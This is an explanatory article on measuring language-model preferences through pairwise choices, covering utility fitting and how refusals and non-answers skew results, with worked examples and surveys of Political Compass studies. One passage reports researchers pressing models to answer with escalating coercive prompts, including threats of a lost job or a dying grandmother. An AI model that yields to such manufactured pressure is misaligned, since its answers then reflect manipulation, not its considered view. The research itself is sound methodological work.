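# Refusals, Indifference and Forced Answers When Language Models Are Asked Which of Two Things They Prefer

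## Pairwise preference prompts and the ways a model can decline to choose

Pairwise preference elicitation measures what a large language model favours. A researcher describes two things, asks the model which it prefers, repeats this for many pairs, and uses the choices to compute a number for each thing, which economists call a utility. The gap between two utilities predicts how often the model picks one thing over the other. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which applies the method to models' views on teaching, traces it to an idea from psychology, Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment.

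The method requires the model to choose between two options, but models often don't. When a researcher asks whose life to save, a model may reply that it takes no position, that both lives count equally, or that it would need to know more. Any reply that picks neither option is a non-answer. It can't be used in the calculation as it stands, so the researcher has to decide how to handle it, and that decision can change the resulting utilities.

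### From one prompt to a fitted utility

Here is a complete prompt of the usual kind, with a harmless pair of options:

> Which of these would you prefer?
>
> Option A: A week in a cottage by the sea.
>
> Option B: A week in a cottage in the mountains.
>
> Respond with only "A" or "B".

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this layout with 500 short descriptions of possible events, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. Later studies have borrowed their set-up. One of their sample prompts offers a choice between saving OpenAI's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from deletion and saving a child from a terminal illness. The last line makes this a forced choice by permitting only the two options as answers. A less restrictive prompt adds a neutral option such as "no preference".

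A single answer is weak evidence of a preference, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may answer differently next time. Mazeika and colleagues therefore give the model most prompts ten times, at a temperature of 1.0. (Temperature controls the randomness; at 0 the model always picks the most likely word.) They also ask each question with the options in both orders and average the answers, because some models tend to choose one letter regardless of which option it labels.

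Suppose the model picks the sea in all ten runs when the sea is Option A, and in seven of ten when it is Option B. The model has picked the sea in 17 of 20 runs, a choice frequency of 0.85. A researcher who used only one order would have recorded 1.0 or 0.7.

To get from 0.85 to utilities, Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model. It treats the utility of an option as a quantity that wobbles from one asking to the next along a bell curve. Each asking amounts to one random draw for the sea and one for the mountains, and the larger draw wins. The chance that option x beats option y is then

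P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

P(x ≻ y) is the probability that the language model picks x over y. The centre of x's bell curve is μ(x), which researchers report as x's fitted utility. The variance σ²(x) measures how widely x's utility spreads around that centre. The two variances are added because the difference between two independent draws also follows a bell curve, whose variance is the sum of theirs. Φ is the cumulative function of the standard bell curve, which converts any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98.

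In the cottage example, Φ converts about 1.04 into 0.85. If both variances equal 1, the square root of their sum is about 1.41, so the sea's fitted utility is 1.04 × 1.41, or about 1.47, higher than that of the mountains. Only this difference has meaning, so the researcher could write the two utilities as 1.47 and 0 or as 11.47 and 10. With hundreds of options, a computer searches for the values that make the full set of recorded choices most probable.

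*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) simplifies this by giving every option the same variance of 1, and fits 500 concepts from 12,500 comparisons. It also replaces written replies with the probabilities that the language model assigns to the possible answers as its next word, rescaled to add up to one. This rescaling can hide a non-answer completely. If a model puts 3 per cent on "A", 1 per cent on "B" and 96 per cent on the start of some other sentence, the rescaled record shows a 75 to 25 preference for A.

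Five hundred options make 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues ask about only some of them. They start with a random selection, fit the utilities, and then choose pairs whose utilities look close and whose members have had few comparisons. This saves money, but it also steers the questioning towards pairs on which a clear preference is least likely, where one would expect the most ties and non-answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) instead forces a choice on every possible pair, in both orders and several wordings, for items that range from jokes to the moral dilemmas in the Moral Machine dataset.

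### What a non-answer can mean

Nothing in the formula corresponds to a non-answer, and a non-answer can express at least five different things.

| Kind | Example reply | What would bring a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "As an AI, I don't take sides on whose life matters more." | A role or wording in which the model regards choosing as acceptable |
| Indifference | "Both cottages sound equally good." | A slight improvement to either |
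| Incomparability | "The sea and the mountains offer such different things that I can't rank them." | Perhaps a large improvement; a slight one does not help |
| Dependence on missing detail | "That depends on the season and on whether you swim." | The missing detail |
| Unreadable output | An empty reply, or "Option C" | A clearer format, or a better program for reading replies |

The answer "I can't choose between these" could belong in any row of this table. It may mean that training discourages the model from choosing, that it rates the options equally, that it has no way of weighing one against the other, or that the question leaves out too much information. A program that accepts only a bare "A" or "B" will record it as unreadable.

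The right number to record when a model doesn't choose depends on how it responds. An answer of indifference measures the gap between the two utilities as zero, whereas a refusal leaves the gap unknown, since it could be zero or enormous. "It depends" suggests that the researcher has combined two questions. For example, the model may prefer a cottage by the sea in July and one in the mountains in January. An empty reply usually provides no information about the model's preference.

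### Completeness and the small-improvement test

Indifference and incomparability are especially easy to confuse, and the difference between them goes to the foundations of utility. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the chooser prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. Mazeika and colleagues state this condition and use the term "preferential gaps" for pairs on which an agent has not decided. Anyone who fits a number to every option has assumed completeness in advance, since of any two numbers either one is larger or they are equal. (Mazeika and colleagues also treat a model's decisiveness as a proxy for completeness. That sits oddly with their definition, under which a chooser who is indifferent between everything has complete preferences.)

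Economists face the same problem when they study people's choices. Danan, in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that choices reveal preferences straightforwardly only if we assume completeness, meaning that a person can rank any two options, if only as equally good. A shopper who has to take one of two jars will take one whether or not she can rank them.

Philosophers have a test for whether two options are equally good, which Chang (2002) sets out in *The Possibility of Parity* and credits to Ronald de Sousa. The test starts with two options, A and B, neither of which is better than the other, and improves A slightly to get A+. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, so if it isn't, A and B are not equally good. Chang's example is a choice between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher. If neither career is better, adding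 $1,000 to the lawyer's pay does not seem to make the legal career better, which suggests that the two are not equally good.

A sceptic can object that one of the careers is better, or that they are equal, and that we can't tell. Chang answers with a case that is hard to blame on ignorance. Someone may judge that a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse than a cup of jasmine tea, and that a slightly more fragrant jasmine tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. Nobody is better placed than the drinker to judge how the drinks taste to her. It is far from clear that a language model's reports about its own preferences deserve the same trust, so the sceptic's objection is harder to answer for models.

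Chang argues that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal, rather than incomparable. Her argument uses a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo. Each is slightly worse than the last in a single respect of creativity, and the final one is so bad that anyone could rank him below Mozart. If no single small step can make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart, Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too, even though neither is more creative and they are not equal. The dispute matters little to someone who only records choices, because parity and strict incomparability can both persist when one option is slightly improved, and the word "incomparability" can cover both.

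Economists have developed a similar test based on observed choices. *Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) relaxes a standard axiom about consistent choice and shows that an observer may be able to tell an indifferent chooser from an indecisive one from these choices alone. Someone who is indifferent between A and B treats them as interchangeable when comparing either with a third option, whereas someone who is indecisive prefers A+ to A but not to B. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) applies this method to choices that vary at random, as a sampled language model's do. An even split between two options does not by itself show whether the model is indifferent or indecisive.

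In the cottage example, suppose that a different language model splits its forced answers evenly between sea and mountains, so that the two have the same fitted utility. The researcher adds a free breakfast to the seaside cottage and confirms that this is an improvement, because the model picks the seaside cottage with breakfast over the same cottage without it 90 per cent of the time. The researcher then asks the model to choose between the seaside cottage with breakfast and the mountain cottage. If the model was indifferent and all variances are equal, the Thurstonian formula predicts that it will again pick the seaside cottage 90 per cent of the time. If it does so only 55 per cent of the time, incomparability is a better description than indifference.

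A modeller could still fit these results with utilities by giving the mountains a very large variance, which would outweigh the effect of breakfast. The researcher should therefore also run the test with breakfast offered in the mountains instead. If the results are again 90 and 55 per cent, no set of means and variances can fit both tests, because the first requires the mountains to have a far larger variance than the sea and the second requires the reverse.

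However, the test can't distinguish refusal from incomparability, because a model that declines on principle to rank two lives will still decline after the researcher improves one of them. Researchers need other evidence to tell which is happening, such as the reasons the model gives or what it does in a role where choosing is acceptable.

### Why models decline

Developers train models to stay neutral on contested matters. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, tells the model to generally give context on moral questions without taking a stance, though it should plainly call genocide and slavery wrong (OpenAI, 2025). Approved replies include "I don't have any opinions on that" to a question about affirmative action, and a balanced comparison to a question about whether to adopt a dog or go to a breeder. OpenAI's stated reason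 is that an assistant exists to help humanity, not to shape it. A separate fairness rule tells models that help with decisions not to show preference based on demographic details or protected traits unless law or context requires it. This rule seems to cover many questions about whose life to save.

When a user insists on an answer, the reply OpenAI approves depends on the question. If the user demands that the model pick a side in a debate, OpenAI's example of a good reply is to flip an imaginary coin and announce the result. A researcher who forces that kind of answer records a choice but learns nothing about the model's preference. But when a user asks for only "yes" or "no" on whether one may misgender a person to stop a nuclear war, OpenAI wants a "yes" and marks the reply that calls the question complex as a violation. OpenAI also describes refusing to discuss a polarizing topic as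 "itself a form of agenda".

OpenAI announced the current edition of its Model Spec, reorganised around five values, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new text lets a model take a side when someone asks but otherwise tells it to approach questions objectively. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them philosophically and practically similar.

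Anthropic takes a similar position. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its current statement of how Claude should behave, the company asks Claude to lean towards balanced information on political questions and generally not to volunteer political opinions, just as most professionals who deal with the public don't (quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*). Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had also trained Claude to avoid swaying users on "high-stakes political questions". Anthropic takes this approach because it wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair.

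Both companies mostly discourage opinions that nobody asked for, but in a preference experiment the researcher asks for one. A refusal may therefore reflect training that restricts opinions more than the written policy does.

Some benchmarks also reward models for declining to choose. TrustLLM, a collection of trustworthiness tests, contains a preference set that offers the model two contrasting ideas, ideologies or lifestyles. aiXamine, a testing platform that uses the set, treats refusal as the right answer and scores a model by the percentage of questions it refuses. A model with a perfect score would give researchers no choices from which to estimate its preferences.

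### Five treatments

Researchers who meet a non-answer have five main ways of handling it:

- Force an answer, by permitting only the two options or by comparing only the probabilities of "A" and "B".
- Ask again, often in more insistent words, until the model picks.
- Count the non-answer as a tie, worth half a choice to each option (half-win coding).
- Drop it, and fit the utilities to the choices that remain.
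- Model it separately, as a third response with a probability of its own.

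## How the treatment of non-answers changes a fitted utility: a worked example

The same replies can produce utilities that differ in size, and even in direction, depending on how a researcher treats non-answers. In this example with invented data, a researcher asks a language model 100 times whether it prefers x or y, with x first in half of the queries. The model picks x 30 times, picks y 10 times and gives 60 non-answers. Each order produces 15 choices of x, 5 of y and 30 non-answers.

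With only two options, the fitting takes one line. If the combined spread in the Thurstonian formula, √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)), equals 1, then

μ(x) − μ(y) = Φ⁻¹(share of choices that go to x)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and converts a probability back into a gap between utilities. Setting the spread to 1 only fixes the unit. With a variance of 1 for each option, as in the cottage example, every gap would be 1.41 times as large and the predicted choices would be the same.

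### Counting the same 100 replies

Dropping the 60 non-answers leaves 30 choices of x out of 40, a share of 0.75 and a gap of 0.67. The gap would be the same if the model had answered all 100 queries and picked x 75 times, so it does not reflect how often the model declined.

Researchers often drop some replies even when they force a choice. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, the prompt labels the two options with random letters and tells the model to return one of them. The researchers discard any output that matches neither letter, so some pairs have more usable answers than others. They then divide one option's wins by the total wins of both, which gives 30/40 in the example. They do the same with human votes on pairs of jokes, dropping the "neither funnier" answers and keeping only votes for one joke or the other.

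Half-win coding adds 30 wins to each side, so x now has 60 out of 100, a share of 0.60 and a gap of 0.25. This makes sense if the 60 replies express indifference, but the arithmetic is the same if they are refusals. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) points out that this coding violates the binomial assumption behind the usual formulas, which treat each comparison as a full win or a full loss, but adds that it can still work well in practice if the aim is only to estimate strengths. The violation does affect estimates of precision. In the example, the binomial formula gives the share a standard error of 0.049, but the standard error of the actual scores is 0.030, because scores of 1, ½ and 0 in these proportions vary less than full wins and losses.

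Forcing an answer requires new queries, and the original replies don't show how the model would answer them. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) still uses the standard instruction to respond with only "A" or "B" for models that answer without reasoning first. Suppose that under such a prompt the model again picks x 30 times and y 10 times, and answers "A" the other 60 times, whichever option A stands for. The orders are balanced, so x and y each gain 30 choices. The share is 0.60 and the gap is 0.25, the same as with half-win coding, although the 60 extra answers contain no information about x or y.

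But a forced prompt might also bring out a preference. If 45 of the 60 non-answers become choices of y and 15 become choices of x, then x has 45 out of 100 and the gap is −0.13. y then has the higher utility, even though the model picked x three times as often as y when it was free to decline. The original replies are compatible with any gap from −0.52, if all 60 go to y, to 1.28, if all 60 go to x.

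Asking again can reproduce either dropping or forcing. Suppose that the researcher repeats the question in the same words after each non-answer, and that each attempt is independent, with the same chances as the first: 0.3 for x, 0.1 for y and 0.6 for another non-answer. The 60 non-answers produce about 18 more choices of x, 6 of y and 36 non-answers, and each later round adds choices in the same ratio of three to one. If the researcher continues until every query has an answer, the share of x is

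0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6² + … = 0.3 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75

which is the result of dropping, at an average cost of 2.5 queries per answer. The attempts are not independent if the model can see its earlier refusal in the conversation, since it may then repeat it.

More insistent wording moves the result towards the one that forcing gives. Suppose the researcher repeats the question once in the original words, then forces an answer in the 36 cases still without one. If those answers split three to one in favour of y, as in the forced example above, x ends up with 30 + 18 + 9 = 57 choices and a gap of 0.18. With two plain repeats before the forced prompt, x would have about 64. The fitted utility therefore depends partly on how many times the researcher repeats the question before forcing an answer.

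| Treatment | Counted for x | Counted for y | Gap | Units of Y equal to one unit of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the non-answers | 30 | 10 | 0.67 | 3.9 |
| Half-win coding | 60 | 40 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| Force, and the 60 become "always A" | 60 | 40 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| Force, and 45 of the 60 go to y | 45 | 55 | −0.13 | 0.8 |
| Ask again in the same words until an answer comes | 75 | 25 | 0.67 | 3.9 |
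| Ask again once, then force | 57 | 43 | 0.18 | 1.4 |

(Modelling the non-answer as a third response requires a different formula, so it has no row here.)

More queries would not make these results agree. With 40 usable answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the dropped share is about 0.62 to 0.88, which already excludes the forced share of 0.45. Ten times as many queries would narrow the interval around 0.75, making that figure look more certain even if it is wrong.

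*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* includes a correction for forced answers that carry no information. The researchers note that models often refuse difficult ethical choices and may state that they are picking at random. They therefore assume that each answer is a fair coin flip with probability α and otherwise follows the utilities:

P(x ≻ y) = α/2 + (1 − α)s

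where s is the share that x would get without coin flips. In the "always A" case, balanced orders make the 60 empty answers look like coin flips. Putting α = 0.6 into 0.60 = α/2 + (1 − α)s gives s = 0.75, so the correction recovers the result of dropping. But the researchers estimate one α for each ranking that they fit, not one for each pair. If easier pairs bring α down to 0.3, the same 60 to 40 split gives s = 0.64.

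When non-answers are rare, how we treat them hardly changes the fitted utilities. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, analyses the choices of 303 students in Vienna who compared six European universities, two at a time, for a term abroad. Between London and Paris, 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. London's share is 0.67 if we drop the 26, 0.66 with half-win coding and 0.61 if we give all 26 to Paris. Across all the pairs, half-win coding gave the same ranking and nearly the same utilities as a model with a separate category for "no preference". Cattelan warns that the results can differ when such answers are common. In her data they make up at most 22 per cent of the answers for any pair, compared with 60 per cent in the invented example.

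### From gaps to exchange rates

The last column of the table follows Mazeika and colleagues, who convert utilities into exchange rates. For each good, they fit a curve to the utilities of different quantities n:

U(n) = a ln(n) + b

Here a measures how quickly utility rises with quantity, and b is the utility of a single unit, because ln(1) = 0. In the example, let x be one unit of good X and y one unit of good Y, with a = 0.5 for both. One unit of X is worth n units of Y when

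b(X) = 0.5 ln(n) + b(Y), so n = exp(gap / 0.5)

Taking the exponential of the gaps magnifies the differences between them. If x is one life in one country and y is one life in another, the researcher could report that the model values a life in the first country as much as 3.9, 1.7 or 0.8 lives in the second, depending on the treatment of non-answers. The most extreme outcomes of forcing an answer would give 0.35 and 13.

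The exchange rate is just as sensitive to a. If a were 0.25, the three rates would be about 14.8, 2.8 and 0.6. The example keeps a fixed, which is reasonable if the model readily compares different quantities of the same good and declines only when the goods differ. This difference in refusal rates distorts the exchange rate. If the model declined equally often in both kinds of comparison, half-win coding would shrink a along with the gap, and the exchange rate would change much less.

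### Ties can also widen the bell curves

The example has so far fixed the combined spread at 1, but Mazeika and colleagues estimate a separate variance for every option. A share near one half can therefore result from means that are close together or from wide bell curves. For example, a share of 0.60 fits a gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 and a gap of 0.67 with a combined spread of 2.66 equally well.

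Other comparisons help to decide between these explanations, but they can also push the fit towards wide curves. Suppose the model declines every question involving a human life and the researcher codes these refusals as ties. The life then ties with both a good option G and a bad option B. But the model picks G over B 98 per cent of the time, which implies a gap of 2.05 between them, so the life can't have the same mean as both.

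If all variances are equal, as in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, the best fit places the life about halfway between G and B. If G and B stay where they are, the fitted utilities predict that G will beat the life about 85 per cent of the time, far from the recorded 50. If variances are free, the fit can instead give the life a very large variance. With a combined spread of 10, the prediction drops to 54 per cent, much closer to the data. But raising the life's mean by a whole unit then changes the predicted shares by only about four percentage points. A researcher who reports the mean alone will present the life as a middling outcome, even though the replies contain no information about its value.

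### When the choice itself causes the non-answer

Dropping gives the right result if the 40 remaining answers are a fair sample of what the model would have chosen in all 100 queries. Hatzinger and Dittrich (2011), in *prefmod*, a presentation of software for paired comparisons, distinguish three cases:

- An answer is missing completely at random if its chance of being absent has nothing to do with any of the choices. In Cattelan's data, 91 students accidentally overlooked the question about Paris and Milan, which probably belongs here.
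- It is missing at random if that chance depends only on what the researcher has observed.
- It is missing not at random if the chance also depends on the choice that the researcher never saw.

A researcher can correct for causes that are on record, such as the order of the options. Suppose, unlike before, that the model declines more often when y comes first. With x first, it gives 24 choices of x, 6 of y and 20 non-answers. With y first, it gives 6, 4 and 40. The totals are still 30, 10 and 60, so dropping still gives 0.75. But the shares within the two orders are 0.80 and 0.60, which average 0.70, for a gap of 0.52. The pooled share is too high because the order that favours x supplied three quarters of the answers. The main analysis in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* pools the orders in this way, and the researchers use the average of the two only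 as a check. (Asking again until every query has an answer would also give 0.70, because each order would then contribute 50 answers.)

Survey researchers use a similar correction, called post-stratification, which reweights respondents so that each group counts according to its true size. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025) explains that this is justified if some external characteristic of employees affects both their satisfaction and whether they respond, but that it can fail or even add bias if satisfaction itself determines who responds. Averaging the two orders could fail in the same way. If the model would have picked x 80 times had it answered every query, averaging moved the estimate from 0.75 to 0.70, away from the true value.

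If the forced split of 45 to 55 shows what the model would have chosen in the original replies, then it declined 15 of the 45 queries on which it favoured x (a third) and 45 of the 55 on which it favoured y (82 per cent). This could happen if choosing y were more likely to look prejudiced. Most of the missing answers would have been choices of y, so dropping them raises x's share from 0.45 to 0.75.

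Hatzinger and Dittrich express this dependence in a formula:

P(missing | c) = exp(γ + βc) / (1 + exp(γ + βc))

where c is 1 if the unseen choice is x and −1 if it is y. The number γ sets the general level of non-answers, and β measures how far they depend on the choice. If β is 0, the model declines equally often whichever option it favours, and dropping is correct. With γ = 0.41 and β = −1.10, the formula reproduces the refusal rates of one third and 82 per cent.

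The counts of 30, 10 and 60 fit both versions perfectly. There are three unknowns (the true share, γ and β), but the counts give only two independent numbers because they must add up to 100. Asking the same question more times would not help. The researcher needs other evidence, such as related comparisons or answers given in a different setting, and must assume that the same preferences apply there too.

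Even with several options, the evidence is often too weak to show whether answers are missing completely at random or missing not at random. Cattelan writes that telling the two apart may take a very large number of observations, and that the software for such models handles at most six options. Dittrich, Francis and colleagues (2012), in *Missing observations in paired comparison data*, suggest that these are the two most common ways for answers to go missing in paired comparisons. When they applied their method to people's comparisons of five qualities of a good teacher, they found little evidence that answers were missing not at random. That is only mildly reassuring for questions about whose life to save, where a model's training may discourage one answer more than the other.

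Researchers sometimes drop whole questions, which can remove the most sensitive part of a topic. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares language models' answers with those of people in a European survey, and its main analysis leaves out any question that at least one model refused completely. Two of the omitted questions, on where respondents stood between left and right and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work, were also the two that people most often left unanswered, at 14.9 and 13.2 per cent. The main results therefore measure agreement only on the remaining questions, which may be easier to agree on.

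### How other comparisons fill in a refused pair

Fitted utilities can predict an answer to a question even when every response to it has been dropped. Suppose that a model always declines to choose between saving life P and saving life Q, but will compare either with a sum of money. It picks P over the money 95 per cent of the time and Q over the money 90 per cent of the time. If every pair has a combined spread of 1, P lies 1.64 above the money and Q lies 1.28 above it. The difference is 0.36, and Φ(0.36) is 0.64. The researcher can therefore report that the model prefers P to Q 64 per cent of the time, although it refused to choose between them every time. With a = 0.5, one life of type P would be worth 2.1 lives of type Q.

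If the researcher asked each question 20 times, the preference for P depends on one reply, because P beat the money 19 times and Q beat it 18 times. The result is especially fragile when the shares are close to 0 or 1, because a small change in a share then makes a large change in the gap.

Half-win coding, which counts each refusal as a tie, would largely erase the preference for P. With 20 refusals to choose between P and Q, refitting all three pairs lowers P's predicted share against Q from 64 to about 53 per cent. The ties outweigh the indirect evidence from the other two pairs because an even split gives a more precise estimate of how far apart two options are than a lopsided split of the same number of answers.

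Predicting unasked comparisons is one of the main uses of a utility model, which is a reason to accept the indirect estimate. But a researcher who doubts the prediction for an unasked pair can ask the language model about it, and this check isn't available for a refused pair. The refusal is also a reason to suspect that the language model handles this question differently from questions about money.

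Mazeika and colleagues ask about only some pairs. They describe an optional last step in which the researcher predicts the choices for unasked pairs, adds the sufficiently confident predictions to the data as "pseudolabels", and fits the utilities again. If a program treated refused pairs as unasked, this step could add an inferred preference to the data as though the model had stated it. A prediction of 64 per cent would probably not be confident enough. But if P beat the money 99 per cent of the time and Q beat it 80 per cent of the time, the prediction would be 93 per cent.

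### Groups of options with no common scale

The estimate for P and Q depends on the comparisons with money. Suppose the model ranks lives against lives and goods against goods, but declines every question that sets a life against a good. Once the declined questions are dropped, the remaining comparisons form two separate groups. Adding 5 to the utility of every life would not change the predictions for any question the model answered, so the data are compatible with any exchange rate between lives and goods.

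Cattelan states that researchers can combine two sets of paired comparisons only if the sets share at least one option. Butler and Whelan prove the corresponding result for the Bradley-Terry model, which is similar to the Thurstonian model but replaces the bell curve with a similar curve. If no chain of comparisons connects two options, every probability of preferring one to the other, from 0 to 1, fits the data equally well.

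A weaker form of the problem arises when comparisons connect the groups but all go the same way. Butler and Whelan cite Ford's 1957 condition that finite estimates exist only if the options cannot be divided into two groups such that one group won every comparison between them. If the model picks the life every time it answers a comparison between a life and a good, the best-fitting gap between lives and goods is infinite, and the fitting procedure may never converge. Dropping many non-answers makes this more likely, since a single answer favoring a good over a life may be all that keeps the gap finite.

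*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* reports this problem in human votes on the Moral Machine dilemmas. The 60 kinds of person in those votes split into a group of 54 and a group of 6 that were not connected by wins in both directions. The paper uses 50 kinds drawn at random from the larger group. Its jokes still formed a single group after the "neither funnier" votes were dropped.

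Fitting software may return a number even when the groups are separate. Many programs pull all utilities slightly towards zero to keep them finite, and this pull then determines where the lives stand relative to the goods. Half-win coding also produces a number, because counting each tie as half a win in both directions connects the groups. But if all the links are ties, a typical life gets about the same utility as a typical good. Reporting a separate scale for each group is safer unless the researcher can find connecting questions that the model will answer.

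## Pressing for an answer: the Political Compass Test and repeated asking

Two years before Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to forced choices, researchers were forcing language models to take sides in political questionnaires. They often used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each one, with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives a position on two scales, from left to right on the economy and from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions. Respondents take a side on each proposition rather than choose a preferred option, but when a model takes no side, researchers face the same decision about how to treat a non-answer.

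In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues reviewed 12 studies that gave the Political Compass Test to a language model. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one of the four options, and some described this as a way to bring out the model's true behaviour. Röttger and colleagues tested that idea by removing the instruction.

### Ten models without a forcing instruction

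The experiments date from January 2024 and used models that are now old: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, Zephyr (which is derived from Mistral), and two versions each of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model received all 62 propositions at temperature 0, with the four options listed but without an instruction to pick one. A program counted a reply as valid if it named exactly one option.

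The two Mistral versions gave valid answers most often, to 75.8 and 71.0 per cent of the propositions. Llama 2 ranged from 6.5 per cent for the smallest model to 45.2 per cent for the middle one. The newer GPT-3.5 answered one of the 62 propositions, while Zephyr, the older GPT-3.5 and both versions of GPT-4 answered none. All 12 of the earlier studies had tested some version of GPT-3.5, so most of the published results described a model that hardly ever takes a side unless forced to.

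Two of the researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies, ten from each model. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion, typically because it was an AI. Apart from such statements, 63 of the 100 replies argued for both sides of the proposition, 22 argued for one side, 6 refused to give any answer and 9 did none of these things. The figure of 6 is uncertain because the two readers at first disagreed about 18 replies, and in ten of those only one of them saw a refusal. It also depends on a narrow definition of refusal. Most of the 95 would qualify if the term covered any reply in which the model declines to choose, for instance because it is an AI.

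A human reader could record which way the 22 one-sided replies lean without pressing the model for an answer. The 63 two-sided replies are harder to interpret, since they could express indifference, incomparability or a trained habit of balance.

### Four ways of insisting

Röttger and colleagues next added one of four instructions to the end of the prompt, each more forceful than the one before:

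1. Only answer with the label.
2. You have to pick one of the four options, and only answer with the label.
3. The same, with the addition "or I will lose my job".
4. The same again, with the further threat that "my grandmother will die".

More forceful prompts did not reliably produce more valid answers. They did for the older GPT-3.5, and both GPT-3.5 versions gave valid answers at least 80.6 per cent of the time. But Zephyr and the newer Mistral gave the most valid answers under the mildest wording. The Llama 2 models complied with the two plain instructions but stopped giving valid answers when the prompt mentioned a lost job or a dead grandmother. Both versions of GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers under any wording. The older Mistral answered every proposition under all four wordings.

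Repeating a question in increasingly forceful wording would therefore get a researcher more answers from one model and fewer from another. Comparing models with a single forcing prompt would also leave some of them out almost completely, and which ones would depend on the prompt.

### Do forced answers hold still?

These counts show only whether a model answered, not whether it would give the same answer to a slightly different question. To test that, Röttger and colleagues took the two models that had complied most, the older Mistral and the newer GPT-3.5, and rephrased the opening question in ten ways while keeping the threat of a lost job. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart but moved a long way within it. Mistral's economic score, on a scale from −10 to 10, went from −3.6 to −6.0 when the prompt asked how it "perceives" a proposition instead of asking for its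 "perspective". The largest shifts were greater than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for the 2020 election.

Answers to single propositions were even less stable. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when it asked for its "view". Its answers reversed in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral's did so on 14.

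The last experiment dropped the four options. The researchers asked the same two models to write, for example, a blog post about each proposition and to take a clear stance in it. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched those of human readers in at least 99 per cent of a sample. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing in its own prose on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition.

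If the forced format had uncovered opinions that the models otherwise hid, we would expect some changes in each direction. A completely one-sided pattern looks more like a habit tied to the format, either agreeing with questionnaire items, arguing against propositions in essays, or both. Röttger and colleagues cite an earlier test consistent with this, in which GPT-3.5 came out substantially more centrist after the researchers negated the propositions. Only reversing the proposition can remove this kind of habit, because "agree" and "disagree" keep their meanings when the order of the options is swapped.

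The essays aren't unforced opinions either, since the prompt for them also required a stance. Röttger and colleagues conclude that researchers should make "local" claims about how a model answers in a particular setting rather than general claims about its values.

### Newer models in fourteen languages

Newer models comply more readily, at least in English. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave the same test to seven open models in 14 languages, with 11 phrasings of the prompt and the instruction "Only give one choice". They counted a reply as unknown if it contained a refusal, an error or a remark about being a language model. In English, three Qwen 3 models gave no unknown replies, and the other four models (two versions each of Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse) gave them between 0.3 and 1.8 per cent of the time.

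Those four did worse in Persian, where the rate ran from 2.3 to 24.8 per cent. The highest figure of all was 29.3 per cent, for the smaller Llama 3.1 in Russian. (The text of the study gives these numbers as percentages, but the caption of its table calls them counts. If they are counts out of 62, the true rates are about 1.6 times as high.)

Gurgurov and colleagues suspect that the differences reflect how much training data each language had, but their table fits that explanation badly. The smaller Llama 3.1 gave unknown replies 27.0 per cent of the time in Spanish, which its developer officially supports, and 5.5 per cent in Persian, which it doesn't. The larger Aya Expanse had its highest rates of unknown replies in Persian and Czech, both of which it supports. Refusal training that had a stronger effect in some languages than in others could also produce this pattern. The data can't show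 which explanation is right because one category combines refusals with errors.

The study's main finding is that a model's political position differs between languages. For the smaller Llama 3.1, however, the comparison is between an almost complete English questionnaire and a Russian one missing about three in ten answers, so some of the difference could come from which propositions the model did not answer.

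### The same models as judges and debaters

Giving a model a different task can have a similar effect to pressing it with instructions. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect for questions on which people disagree. The researchers put each question to five models in several ways, always with a neutral option. In one, the model answered the question itself. In another, it judged two short texts that argued for opposite answers, both written by a second copy of the same model. In a third, two copies debated for three rounds and another copy picked the winner or declared a tie. The table gives the percentage of neutral results on 100 controversial questions from the debate site procon.org.

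| Model | Answering | Judging two texts | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90 | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 18 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | 0 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 0 | 64 |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 13 | 38 |

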